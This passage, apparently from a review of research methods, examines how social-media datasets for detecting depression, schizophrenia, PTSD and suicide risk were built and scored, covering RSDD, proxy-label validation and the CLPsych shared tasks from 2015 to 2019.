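The Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis collection (RSDD) is one of the most careful attempts to make proxy labels work. To build it, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, searched a public archive of Reddit posts from January 2006 to October 2016 for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with". According to the Georgetown IR Lab, which distributes the data, the phrase had to appear within 80 characters of a mention of depression, and the software skipped statements about other people, such as a mother's diagnosis. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) still lists RSDD among the most commonly used public data sets.

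Suppose Ana had written, "Got diagnosed with depression last week, at least it has a name now." The search would find her, but she would enter the collection only if she had written at least 100 earlier posts outside the mental health forums. Three lay readers would then judge whether she was claiming a diagnosis, and two had to say yes. The false matches they caught most often were hypothetical statements, denials and quotations of somebody else. This left 9,210 diagnosed users.

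Yates and colleagues chose as control users only people who had never posted in a mental health subreddit (a forum within Reddit) or used a term related to depression or mental health. They then deleted all of the diagnosed users' posts that were in those subreddits or contained such terms. Without this step, a classifier could score almost perfectly by looking for the word "depression".

Next they matched the groups by interest. For each user they calculated the share of posts in each subreddit, and they compared two users with the Hellinger distance:

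$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two users' shares in subreddit *i*. The distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 for users with no subreddit in common. If Ana splits her posts evenly between football and cooking, somebody who posts only about football is at a distance of 0.54 from her. Each diagnosed user received the 12 nearest control users, leaving out anyone whose number of posts differed by 10% or more. The result was 107,274 control users, slightly under 12 each, so 7.9% of the collection is "depressed". That is close to the 7% of American adults whom the paper cites as having had major depression in 2014, and far more realistic than a data set split evenly in two.

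### What the control users give away

Matching diagnosed and control users on topic and activity keeps a classifier from using either to separate the groups. If the diagnosed users posted mostly about relationships and the control users about video games, a classifier could tell them apart by topic without learning anything about depression. Activity matters because somebody with 3,000 posts has had more chances to mention a diagnosis than somebody with 100, so prolific posters are over-represented among people with stated diagnoses. They have also had more chances to use a word that disqualifies them as control users.

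Yates and colleagues matched users on subreddits and number of posts, but not on age, sex, post length or the years in which they were active. Women and younger adults tend to report more depression, so a classifier that could guess a user's age and sex from their writing would gain some accuracy from that alone.

The exclusion rule creates a subtler difference between the groups. The typical RSDD user has 646 posts, and a control user who wrote that many without mentioning mental health is probably more reserved about personal matters than most people. Deleting the diagnosed users' posts about mental health doesn't select for reserved people in the same way. The two groups may therefore differ in how much they talk about themselves, and I-usage would be a good marker of that whether or not anyone was ill.

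Most data sets have cruder controls. In Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 23 studies drew control users at random, 22 relied on the absence of any disclosure, and only eight matched them to the affected group on characteristics such as age, sex or activity. Another 29 tried to confirm that the control group was free of the condition. Some of the Twitter studies that Di Cara and colleagues reviewed collected controls by searching for the word "the" or for "today is my birthday". In 80 of the 119 data sets, researchers found affected users by searching for keywords or stated diagnoses, and the papers did not make clear whether anyone removed the search terms before training. If nobody did, the classifiers may simply have learned to detect those terms.

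Yates and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their dataset: it includes only people who state a diagnosis, Reddit users may not be typical of the population, and nobody can check whether the statements are true. To find out how much these limits matter, researchers need a group of people whom clinicians have examined.

### Testing proxy labels on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, ran that test for schizophrenia. They built three sets of Twitter users with different proxy labels:

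- 861 followers of the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America, a support organisation. An earlier study had used the same kind of label.
- 412 people who had stated a schizophrenia diagnosis in 2014, after the team had removed the obviously irrelevant posts.
- 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine. The psychiatrists read 635 such statements, each with the ten posts before and after it, and agreed well on which were genuine (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

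The team picked control users from random tweets, choosing only people who had never mentioned schizophrenia. It matched them on language and on their numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed.

For the comparison, 88 patients aged 15 to 35 and 55 healthy volunteers donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. Clinicians had diagnosed the patients through a structured interview and had screened the volunteers. The researchers trained one model on each of the three proxy sets and a fourth on 80% of the patients and volunteers. All four models used common words and phrases, along with LIWC categories. The researchers then tested them on the remaining 20 patients and nine volunteers.

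| Training data | Labelled users / control users | Accuracy on own data | AUC on own data | Accuracy on patients | AUC on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 861 / 539 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Self-reports | 412 / 345 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Appraised self-reports | 153 / 107 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Patients | 68 / 46 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The follower model had the best scores on its own data and the worst on patients, where it found two of the 20 and wrongly flagged five of the nine healthy volunteers. The model trained on appraised self-reports found 15 patients but also flagged eight of the nine volunteers, so it was calling nearly everybody ill. Only the model trained on patients could tell the groups apart, with 14 patients found and one volunteer flagged. (The paper also gives F1 scores for the patient class, which are a poor guide here.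 Flagging all 29 people would give an F1 of 0.82, better than any of the four models.)

The error analysis explains much of the failure. The follower model's strongest signs of schizophrenia were the words "mental health", "help" and "illness", because people who follow a schizophrenia charity often tweet about mental health and random Twitter users seldom do. As a result, it classified a healthy volunteer who joked about being mentally ill as a patient. It also treated swearing as a sign of health and missed a patient who swore a lot. "I'm" counted against schizophrenia in the follower model and for it in the patient model, perhaps because many of the followers were organisations and professionals. Even the model trained on appraised self-reports missed another patient, who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the proxy models had learned the language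 of people who campaign, seek support or speak openly about schizophrenia, which the patients in the study rarely did online.

Some of the drop in scores has other causes. With only 20 patients and nine volunteers, a detector that guesses at random will often get an AUC anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.73. The self-report models, at 0.38 and 0.51, are therefore indistinguishable from chance and from each other, and the apparent advantage of psychiatrists' appraisal on patients could be luck. The follower model's 0.20 is harder to attribute to luck, and it implies a reversed ranking.

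The data also came from different platforms, with all three proxy sets taken from Twitter and 99% of the posts in the patient archives from Facebook. The researchers argued that the two were comparable because their average word representations were similar (0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, where 1 is identical), but comparing averages is a coarse check. The patient model had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same study. It may also have benefited because 83% of the patients had donated Facebook data, compared with only 58% of the volunteers. A rule that called every Facebook user a patient and every Twitter user healthy would be right for 67% of the 143 participants, compared with 62% for calling everyone a patient.

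The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the labels, and it studied schizophrenia, not depression. But it does show that a high score on proxy data is no evidence of a high score on patients, since the two scores went in opposite directions for the follower model. Munmun De Choudhury, who led the 2013 Twitter study of depression and was also on this team, later attributed the gap to "an over-reliance on behavioral proxies" in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025). She also criticizes the rush to scale up the models there.

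### Diagnoses that go out of date

Even a true statement that a doctor diagnosed depression doesn't show that the person was depressed when they wrote each post. Depression often comes in episodes, and RSDD covers nearly 11 years of posts, so a user may have written many of them before becoming ill or long after recovering. Posts from healthy years then end up in the "depressed" group.

The wording of a diagnosis statement sometimes shows when the person was diagnosed. For *RSDD-Time* (2018), researchers randomly selected 598 RSDD diagnosis posts and marked each diagnosis statement and any time expression that belonged to it, such as "two years ago". They gave annotators 300 characters of context on either side of the statement, having found 150 too few.

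In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) analysed the recent activity of people who had previously disclosed a depression diagnosis, reasoning that treatment or other changes may have made the old label irrelevant. Based on their findings, they recommended that researchers record the date of each diagnosis and any other psychiatric conditions, and look for and remove spurious correlations that come from the way the data were collected. They also recommended choosing control users by propensity score matching, which means estimating each person's probability of being in the diagnosed group from their other characteristics and pairing people with similar probabilities.

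Most people with depression also have other conditions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, started with 83,140 Reddit users whose posts contained a mental health term and a phrase of disclosure. Only 1,881 remained after the team required an explicit first-person claim, a sufficient posting history and at least one of eight common conditions. The team then excluded 977 who had named more than one of the eight in the post, to keep the groups distinct. The final sample was 739, under 1% of the original users. These strict rules make the labels clearer, but people with a single condition may not be typical of patients. In the Philadelphia interviews, for example, most of the people in a depressive episode also had generalised anxiety disorder.

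### The case for proxy labels

Defenders of proxy labels can point to the numbers. Yates and colleagues collected more than 9,000 people with stated diagnoses without contacting any of them. Ernala and colleagues, working with one of the largest healthcare systems in the United States, recruited 88 patients and had 20 to test on, too few to separate a weak model from a useless one. Recruiting patients also requires clinical staff, a plan for what to do if somebody is in danger, and consent from people who may be very unwell. Research groups without a hospital partner can't do it at all. With proxies, nobody who is ill has to fill in a form, and researchers can study conditions too rare to turn up in an ordinary survey. (Whether people should be asked before researchers use their posts is a separate question.)

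Ernala and colleagues still wanted to use proxies, but suggested combining several that reach different kinds of people and using stated diagnoses to recruit volunteers for clinical studies. Shani and Stade propose an easier check, giving a validated assessment to a subsample of the users and measuring how strongly the proxy agrees with it. Proxy data seem good enough for developing methods and for studying how people talk about a diagnosis, but a claim about patients needs at least such a subsample, which most published studies lack.

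### Measuring severity

Shani and Stade propose more broadly that researchers stop sorting people into "depressed" and "not depressed" where possible. Only nine of the 164 Twitter papers in Di Cara and colleagues' review used a continuous measure, partly because searching for users who state a diagnosis can't show how ill they are.

Critics of yes-or-no labels point out that symptoms below the diagnostic threshold still impair people's lives, and that patients move above and below it from week to week, so the label depends partly on the day of the assessment. Statistical tests of whether depression forms a separate category usually favour a continuum. With the usual PHQ-9 cutoff of 10, a yes-or-no label puts someone who scores 10 in the same group as someone who scores 27, and in a different group from someone who scores 9.

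Sorting people into depressed and non-depressed groups also discards information about severity. If severity follows a bell curve, splitting people at the middle reduces any correlation with a language marker to about 80% of its true size, and splitting off the top 10% reduces it to about 58%. This loss is serious because the markers in this field are already weak. In Stade's own interview study, for example, the depression-specific markers were significantly related to severity ratings but not to diagnoses.

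Shani and Stade also propose that researchers use validated measures, meaning clinical interviews or tested questionnaires, and prefer measures of processes that several disorders share, such as avoidance or negative mood. They concede that questionnaires have faults too. Some depression questionnaires may measure general distress rather than depression, and the PHQ-9, which its developers designed for primary care, produces many false positives in psychiatric clinics. Two people with the same diagnosis of major depression may not share a single symptom, and a total score doesn't show which symptoms a person has.

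The main objection to severity scores is the cost of collecting them, because somebody has to answer questions. Shani and Stade accept this and ask researchers to improve their measurement one step at a time, for instance by replacing a home-made question with a tested one. They also suggest that university clinics could pool the standard diagnostic interviews that many of them already record. To protect patients, the clinics could release numerical features of the language and keep the words private.

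### Repeating the work when platforms close their data

Better labels would be of limited use if nobody could check the results. Di Cara and colleagues judged that only 44 of the 164 Twitter papers gave enough detail for others to repeat the study. Repeating another 52 would require some guesswork, and the other 68 lacked essential information, such as how the researchers had labelled the data. Six papers offered their code. Reporting was no better in papers from 2020 onwards than in earlier ones. Missing details can hide errors that matter for language markers. For example, standard software often deletes very common words before training, and its lists of such words may include "I" and "my". Readers who don't know which list was used can't tell whether the model was trained on those words.

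Collecting posts has also become harder since 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its programming interface and Reddit soon afterwards cut off Pushshift, the independent archive from which Yates and colleagues had taken their posts. Other teams can no longer easily rebuild such a collection or extend it with newer posts. The Georgetown group's terms for RSDD forbid recipients to share even a single example, which sensibly protects the users but also means nobody can inspect the data without an agreement. Newer methods of collection take more work. Ma and colleagues, for example, found candidates through Brandwatch, a commercial search service that returned only the identifiers of posts, and then retrieved more than six million posts through Reddit's official interface. A team repeating the search now would get somewhat different data, because people delete posts and close accounts.

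One response is to reuse existing collections. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025), an overview of 310 papers from 2019 to 2024, found that the most widely used data came from shared tasks, including the one that CLPsych ran in 2015. Researchers who use the same collection work with the same posts and labels, so their scores are comparable, but they also inherit the same mistakes. The 2015 organisers labelled Twitter users based on the diagnoses those users stated.

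## What did the first CLPsych shared task find in 2015?

The best system in the 2015 task ranked a Twitter user who had stated a diagnosis of depression above a control user about 86 times in 100, whereas ranking by I-usage alone would do so only about 57 times in 100. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the best system did so 89 times in 100. The organisers still wrote that "none of these tasks were solved", and the systems probably partly detected talk about illness, or age, rather than the illness itself.

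### How the organisers built the data

Coppersmith and colleagues searched Twitter for statements such as "I was just diagnosed with depression", and an annotator discarded jokes and quotations. They collected up to 3,000 of each remaining user's most recent public tweets and deleted the one stating the diagnosis, so that systems could not rely on it. They included only users with at least 25 tweets, at least 75% of them in English.

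The control users were random people who had tweeted during two weeks in early 2013. The organisers did not know anyone's age or gender, so they estimated both from the tweets, using software from the World Well-Being Project, a group at the University of Pennsylvania. They paired each diagnosed user with the control user of the same estimated gender whose estimated age was closest.

Matching the controls mattered most for PTSD. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses*, used an earlier version of the collection in which the controls were unmatched. Estimated age alone separated PTSD users from controls with an AUC of 0.74, so a detector could have done well just by picking out older people. For depression, the AUC was only 0.56.

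The match was imperfect, though, because the software guesses age from wording. If depression makes people sound younger, the organisers would have matched depressed users with controls who really are younger, hiding part of the difference the task was meant to find. The organisers also didn't match users on activity. *Mental Illness Detection at the World Well-Being Project* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Sap and colleagues, 2015) reports that diagnosed users in the training data had posted an average of about 17,300 tweets each over the life of their accounts, compared with about 10,800 for control users.

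The training set had 1,146 users: 327 with depression, 246 with PTSD and one control for each of these users. The test set had 600: 150 with depression, 150 with PTSD and 300 controls. Teams ranked the test users three times, to separate depression from controls, PTSD from controls, and depression from PTSD. Before scoring each list, the organisers removed users who weren't part of that comparison, which left 300 people.

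### Average precision

The main score was average precision, which rewards a system for putting affected people near the top of its list. Suppose that a system ranks six people, from most to least likely to be affected, and the true order turns out to be: affected, control, affected, affected, control, control. At each affected person, count what share of the people so far are affected. That gives 1 out of 1, then 2 out of 3, then 3 out of 4. Average precision is the mean of these:

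$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.81$$

Mistakes at the top of the ranking lower average precision the most. If the control user in second place moved up to first, average precision would fall to 0.64, while the AUC would fall only from 0.78 to 0.67. Average precision also depends on the proportion of people affected. Half were affected in this task, so a random order would score about 0.5.

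### The four systems

The University of Maryland's system used supervised topic models. An ordinary topic model only groups words that occur together, so in product reviews it might put "great" and "dislike" in the same topic, since both express opinions. A supervised model is also given a label for each text, such as a star rating, and learns topics that help to predict it, so it would tend to separate the two words. The labels here were the users' diagnoses. Resnik, Armstrong and colleagues (2015), in *The University of Maryland CLPsych 2015 Shared Task System*, found that the tweets alone produced noisy topics, so they started the model from 50 topics learned from students' stream-of-consciousness essays. They combined the topics with weighted word counts as input to a support vector machine.

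They also grouped each person's tweets by week, because a single tweet is too short for a topic model and a whole account is too mixed. Resnik, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) tested this on data from the 2014 hackathon in a companion paper, *Beyond LDA*. With the threshold set to find half of the depressed users, weekly grouping raised precision from 64% to 74%. The team acknowledged the drawback that every week of a depressed user's tweets gets the label "depressed", including weeks when the person was well.

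The Pennsylvania team, from the World Well-Being Project, used 41,687 individual words along with six sets of word groups. There were about 36 times as many words as training users, and the groups reduced the risk of fitting chance patterns in the data. The team learned the groups from other collections, including 56 million tweets and the Facebook posts of about 700 people who had visited an emergency room. It trained a separate classifier on each set of features, then another to weight their scores. It left out anything specific to one illness, such as lists of medicines, so that others could apply the method to new conditions.

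Ted Pedersen of the University of Minnesota, Duluth, entered a much simpler method, described in *Screening Twitter Users for Depression and PTSD with Lexical Decision Lists* (Pedersen, 2015). His software listed every phrase of up to six words that occurred at least 50 times more often in one group's tweets than in the other's. In the best version, users gained a point for each of the depression group's phrases they had ever used and lost a point for each of the control group's. The user ranked highest for depression had used 2,360 of the depression group's phrases and 907 of the control group's, for a score of 1,453.

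The organisers entered a small system of their own, based on sequences of five or six characters. From the training tweets they estimated how probable each sequence *c* was in the writing of group A (say, depression) and group B (controls). A tweet with a set *C* of sequences then scored

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[\log p_A(c) - \log p_B(c)\right]$$

which is positive if the tweet looks more like group A's writing. Because the method works on fragments, "tired" and "tiredddd" still have most of their material in common, whereas a word counter would treat them as unrelated. The software then moved along the user's tweets ten at a time, summarised each window, and took the median over all windows as the user's score.

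### Who did best, and by how much

The organisers published the official scores only as charts, so the exact figures in the table come from the teams' papers, which used different measures. Maryland's figures are AUC on the test users, and Pennsylvania's are average precision from cross-validation on the training users, so the two teams' figures are not comparable.

| System | Depression or control | PTSD or control | Depression or PTSD |
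|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, words only (AUC) | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.827 |
| Maryland, words and topics (AUC) | 0.860 | 0.893 | 0.841 |
| Pennsylvania, profile data only (average precision) | 0.576 | 0.588 | 0.816 |
| Pennsylvania, words only (average precision) | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| Pennsylvania, everything combined (average precision) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.862 |

Maryland had the best average precision in all three comparisons, and Pennsylvania came second. On the test users, Pennsylvania's best models scored above 0.80 each time, with a top score of 0.869 for PTSD against controls. Pedersen's best lists scored between 0.72 and 0.77, although his paper's table and text differ on which comparison got which score. His deliberately random entry scored 0.47 to 0.49.

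Plain words accounted for most of the systems' performance. Adding topics raised Maryland's AUC by only 0.009 to 0.015, and Resnik and colleagues called the performance of word counts perhaps surprisingly good. The best-studied marker, first-person singular pronouns, seems to have mattered little. Maryland removed very common words, probably including "I" and "my", before training. Pedersen's best version also dropped common words that stood alone, including "I", and did about as well as the version that kept them (0.742 against 0.737, averaged over the three comparisons).

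The differences between systems are small for a test of this size. With 150 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.86 runs from about 0.82 to 0.90. Comparing two systems on the same people is more precise, but a gap of 0.015 could still be due to chance. The scores are also slightly high, because a team could submit many versions and the organisers counted the best one. The paper gives AUCs for eight of Maryland's 16 versions. For depression against controls, these were between 0.815 and 0.860, with an average of about 0.835.

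Coppersmith and colleagues also tried to combine all 47 submitted versions, first by averaging the ranks that each user received and then by training a support vector machine on the scores. Neither combination beat Maryland's system. One likely reason is that they included every version, even Pedersen's random one. Many versions were also near-copies of one another and so added little.

### The winner depended on the measure

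Pennsylvania came second on average precision but first when the organisers allowed each system to flag 10% of the control users. Average precision covers the whole ranking, while the second measure covers only one threshold, so a system can do well at that threshold but worse further down the list. For a use in which false alarms are a serious problem, Pennsylvania's system would have been the better choice. The organisers called the result "a cautionary tale" about matching the measure to the intended use.

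The overview labels the vertical axis of its ROC curves "precision", although such curves normally show sensitivity. *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter* (Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman, 2014) uses the same kind of chart and defines "precision" as the share of diagnosed users whom the system labelled correctly, which is sensitivity. A system that found 75% of 150 depressed users and flagged 10% of 150 controls would have a sensitivity of 75%, but with about 113 correct flags and 15 false ones, its precision in the usual sense would be 88%.

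Pennsylvania's paper reports a sensitivity of roughly 0.75 for depression and 0.8 for PTSD at a false positive rate of 10%. It doesn't make clear whether these figures come from the test users or from cross-validation. Sensitivity for separating depression from PTSD was only about 0.4 at the same false positive rate.

### Depression, PTSD or age?

The third comparison looks like the most clinically interesting because it tests whether a program can tell depression from PTSD. Maryland's AUC of 0.841 suggests that it can, but the score may partly reflect a difference in age between the two groups. The organisers matched each diagnosed user with a control but did not match the depressed users with the PTSD users. In the training data, the estimated average age was 21.7 for depression and 27.9 for PTSD.

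That gap explains most of the result. In the earlier version of the collection, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues got an AUC of 0.80 from estimated age alone, against 0.82 from 2,000 topics. Once they controlled for age, only a few words and phrases still distinguished the two groups. Pennsylvania's profile data, which included estimated age and gender, show the same pattern in the table above, scoring 0.816 on depression against PTSD but little better than chance against the matched controls. Maryland's model associated depression with topics including the boy band One Direction, and PTSD with topics including American politics. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues warned that a real application would probably label too many older people as having PTSD.

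They also estimated users' personalities from their tweets. Five personality scores plus age and gender separated depressed users from controls with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for more than 12,000 words and phrases and 0.73 for neuroticism alone. The neuroticism result fits the finding that use of "I" reflects proneness to distress more than depression. But people with certain personalities may also be more likely to announce a diagnosis on Twitter, so the researchers recommended using labels from clinicians.

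### What the scores leave uncertain

Deleting the tweet that disclosed a diagnosis did not remove every mention of the illness. If Ana had tweeted "Got diagnosed with depression last week" and, a month later, "Depression is winning today", the organisers would have deleted only the first. The systems picked up such mentions. "Ptsd" was among the strongest entries in Pedersen's list for PTSD, and one of Maryland's topics for depression contained "mental", "depression" and "health". Nobody knows how far the 2015 scores would have fallen if the organisers had deleted every tweet that mentioned the illness, as Yates and colleagues later did with the posts in RSDD.

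Pedersen's lists also contained accidental features, including fragments of web addresses, masked usernames and a phrase beginning "my answer on", which occurred 2,929 times more often in the PTSD tweets than in the control tweets. The phrase looks like an automatic message from an app, perhaps on very few accounts. Pedersen acknowledged that many features were spurious and wanted a stricter way of choosing them.

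Some of the control users were probably ill. The organisers expected this and had anecdotal evidence of it, but did not try to remove them. Their presence probably lowered the scores only modestly. If 7% of the controls were depressed but otherwise resembled the diagnosed users, an observed AUC of 0.86 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.89. But ill controls make it hard to estimate the false alarm rate, because some apparent false alarms would be correct.

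Half of the people in each comparison with controls had a diagnosis, a far higher share than in the general population, where the organisers expected 7 to 15 times as many false alarms. This difference affects any claim about screening, but the organisers pointed out that it doesn't affect the ranking of the systems, which were all tested on the same people.

The timing of the tweets is a further problem. The organisers took each user's most recent tweets, whether written before or after the diagnosis. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues argued that researchers should at least separate the two periods, since tweets after a diagnosis may be about its consequences, such as medication, rather than symptoms.

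### A common test

In 2014, Coppersmith and colleagues detected 48% of depressed users at a false alarm rate of 10%, and a year later the Pennsylvania team reported 75%. The methods may have improved a great deal, but the earlier study used 5,728 random controls, different features and a different way of testing, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better methods. The organisers made the same point about their own results. Maryland's system and Pedersen's word lists were tested on the same data, so easier data can't explain the gap between them.

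The task's other practical contribution was to match its samples, which the organisers noted few earlier studies of social media and mental health had explicitly done. The PTSD results suggest that age can account for much of the difference found in an unmatched comparison. At the same workshop, Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues applied the method of collecting users by their stated diagnoses more widely, comparing the language of people with ten conditions rather than the task's two.

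## How did the tasks from 2016 to 2021 test for urgency and suicide risk?

A diagnosis of depression, the target in 2015, does not show whether a person needs help today. The next five tasks used targets closer to the decision about who needs help. Systems had to predict how quickly a forum moderator should answer a post, how distressed a child would be decades later, how high readers would rate a person's risk of suicide, and whether a person had attempted suicide. The best systems usually beat simple ones, though often only by a little, and some test sets contained so few urgent cases that the results for one or two people could change which system came first.

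The table gives the best official score each year. In 2016, 2018 and 2021 the organisers' baseline was a plain regression on word counts. The starred figures, calculated from the published label counts, are the best scores a system could get by giving everybody the same label.

| Task | Text | Target | Measure | Best | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Youth forum posts | Four levels of urgency | Macro F1 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
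| 2017 | Youth forum posts | Four levels of urgency | Macro F1 | 0.467 | 0.127* |
| 2018 A | Essays written at 11 | Teacher's rating at 11 | Corrected correlation | 0.579 | 0.493 |
| 2018 B | Essays written at 11 | Distress at 23, 33 and 42 | Corrected correlation | 0.319 | 0.295 |
| 2019 A | Posts in a suicide support forum | Four levels of suicide risk | Macro F1 | 0.481 | 0.147* |
| 2019 B | All Reddit posts | Four levels of suicide risk | Macro F1 | 0.457 | 0.147* |
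| 2019 C | Everyday Reddit posts only | Suicide risk, with controls | Macro F1 | 0.268 | 0.115* |
| 2021, 30 days | Donated tweets | Suicide attempt | F1 | 0.692 | 0.636 |
| 2021, six months | Donated tweets | Suicide attempt | F1 | 0.815 | 0.710 |

### Which posts can't wait?

ReachOut, an Australian non-profit organisation for young people, runs a forum where people aged 14 to 25 support one another, moderated by paid staff and trained volunteers. Milne, Pink and colleagues (2016), in *CLPsych 2016 Shared Task*, released 65,024 posts from the forum and labelled 1,227 of them by urgency. Other members can handle a green post. A moderator should address an amber post at some point and a red post as soon as possible. A post is labelled crisis if its author, or somebody the author knows, is in imminent danger.

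Three of the organisers labelled the posts. They discussed the first 200 or so together, then wrote their reasoning up as a flowchart that starts with whether anybody might come to harm and goes on to current distress, anger at the forum and follow-ups to earlier posts. A post's label can therefore depend on an earlier post. For example, an invented post such as "Bit shaky still, but better than Tuesday" would be amber if Tuesday's post had been red. The organisers then labelled the remaining posts separately. On 977 posts their kappa was 0.706, well above chance but some way from perfect, and they settled the disagreements in person.

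The organisers split the posts by date, so that systems trained on older posts and had to label newer ones, as they would in use. The test set happened to contain only one crisis post, along with 27 red, 47 amber and 166 green ones. (These add up to 241, but the paper gives the total as 280.) The official score was the average F1 over crisis, red and amber. None of the 15 teams found the crisis post, so all got zero for a third of the score. Three teams tied for first at 0.42. One of them, which had an F1 of 0.65 on red posts and 0.61 on amber, would have scored 0.75 if it had found the crisis post without a false alarm. The gap between first place and the median team was only 0.08.

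Results were steadier for coarser distinctions. The best F1 for separating posts that needed a moderator from green ones was 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the baseline. For separating crisis and red posts from the rest, the best F1 was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.38.

The 2017 task used the same forum and labels, and 42 of the 400 test posts were crisis posts. *Using contextual information for automatic triage of posts in a peer-support forum* (Altszyler, Berenstein and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry that took first place on three measures with three different models. The model that was best at finding posts that needed a moderator did so with an F1 of 0.905 but scored only 0.328 on crisis posts, compared with 0.484 for the team's best model for crisis posts. Models that also used the author's history and the surrounding posts tended to be better at finding posts that needed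 a moderator, probably because they could recognise follow-ups, while models that used only the post itself tended to be better at finding the most urgent cases.

Using context also had a drawback. About 89% of the authors in the training set did not appear in the test set, and models with many features seem to have learned the habits of particular people. The macro F1 of one combination of models fell from 0.58 in cross-validation to 0.39 on the test posts. I-usage was among the most important features. It was far higher in crisis posts than in green ones, but almost as high in red posts as in crisis posts, so it was a better sign of distress than of danger.

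The best official macro F1 in 2017 was 0.467. This score is not comparable with the earlier 0.42, because one test set had one crisis post and the other had 42. A later paper, *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts*, allows a fairer comparison because it used the same posts as the 2017 task. It reached 0.572 with features from GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model.

### Did sorting the posts help the moderators?

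*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) reports what happened after ReachOut put a triage system into use in August 2016. The system showed moderators a to-do list of unanswered crisis, red and amber messages beside the forum. On the 2016 test set it had a macro F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the best 2016 entries, but most of this gain probably came from finding the set's only crisis post. The system must have found that post, because without it a score of 0.65 would have required nearly perfect results on red and amber, which its other results rule out. It was slightly worse than the best 2016 entries on both coarser distinctions.

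The evaluation compared moderators' replies before the system launched with their replies after they were trained to use it. The time to a first reply fell by 80% for crisis and red messages and by 77% for amber ones. Some of the drop came from changes in how busy the forum was and how many moderators were online. Once the researchers allowed for these, the system still made a significant difference for green, amber and red messages but not for crisis messages. Moderators were already answering 81% of crisis messages before the system launched, which left little room for improvement. The analysis also included only 739 crisis messages, against 6,264 red ones, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect.

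The paper appears to contain an arithmetic error. It reports that the share of amber messages that got a reply fell from 65% before the launch to 60% after training. But its own counts for the period after training, 5,322 replies to 6,955 messages, give 77%. That rise agrees with the paper's regression, in which amber messages became more likely to get a reply.

The system itself assigned the labels in this evaluation, including those for old messages, so a dangerous post that it misclassified as green would have counted as green throughout. The researchers did not measure whether faster replies helped forum members, but they said that this should be studied.

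### Predicting distress decades ahead

The 2018 organisers looked much further ahead and used childhood essays instead of social media posts. The essays came from the National Child Development Study, which has followed everyone born in Great Britain in one week of March 1958. At 11, the children wrote briefly about how they imagined their lives at 25. Lynn, Goodman and colleagues (2018), in *CLPsych 2018 Shared Task*, gave teams 9,217 of these essays for training and kept 1,000 for testing. In Task A, systems predicted a teacher's rating of the child's behaviour and mood at the time. In Task B, they predicted answers to a nine-question distress scale at 23, 33 and 42, on which a score of 4 or more suggests depression. An advantage over the Twitter and Reddit collections is that nobody entered this sample by posting or by announcing an illness.

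The official score was a correlation corrected for unreliable measurement. Error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them, as short texts do with language markers. If researchers know the reliability of both measures, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the error by dividing by the square root of the product of the two:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.70}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{0.734}$$

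The 0.77 came from a study of the adult distress scale and the 0.70 from work on predicting personality from language. The organisers used the same two figures everywhere, even for the teachers' ratings, which come from a different questionnaire. Dividing every score by the same number raised the scores without changing the ranking. The winning 0.579 in Task A corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.42, and the winning 0.319 in Task B to about 0.23. Anyone using the system would get the observed correlation, because the distress scale and the essays would be just as noisy in practice.

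The same team won both tasks with a plain linear model based on words and short character sequences, which it had meant as a baseline. The essays were clearly informative about the child at 11, where gender and social class together scored only 0.291, but they added little about the adult. Gender and class scored 0.293 in Task B, barely less than the organisers' word counts, and at 42 gender alone beat every system. With about 700 people tested at each age, the winner's lead of 0.024 over word counts could easily be chance. The organisers also tried a model that used the teachers' ratings, gender and class but no essay, and it scored 0.348, higher than any team.

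They added a challenge in which systems had to use a person's childhood essay to generate the essay that person wrote at 50. One team entered, and nearly a third of the essays from its first system were word-for-word copies of essays in the training data.

### Four levels of suicide risk on Reddit

In 2019 the organisers returned to urgency because a yes-or-no screen for suicide risk would flag far more people than clinicians could see, and someone would have to decide whom to contact first. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, asked teams to sort 621 Reddit users into no, low, moderate or severe risk. These users had posted in SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum for people with suicidal thoughts and those worried about them. The data also included 621 control users.

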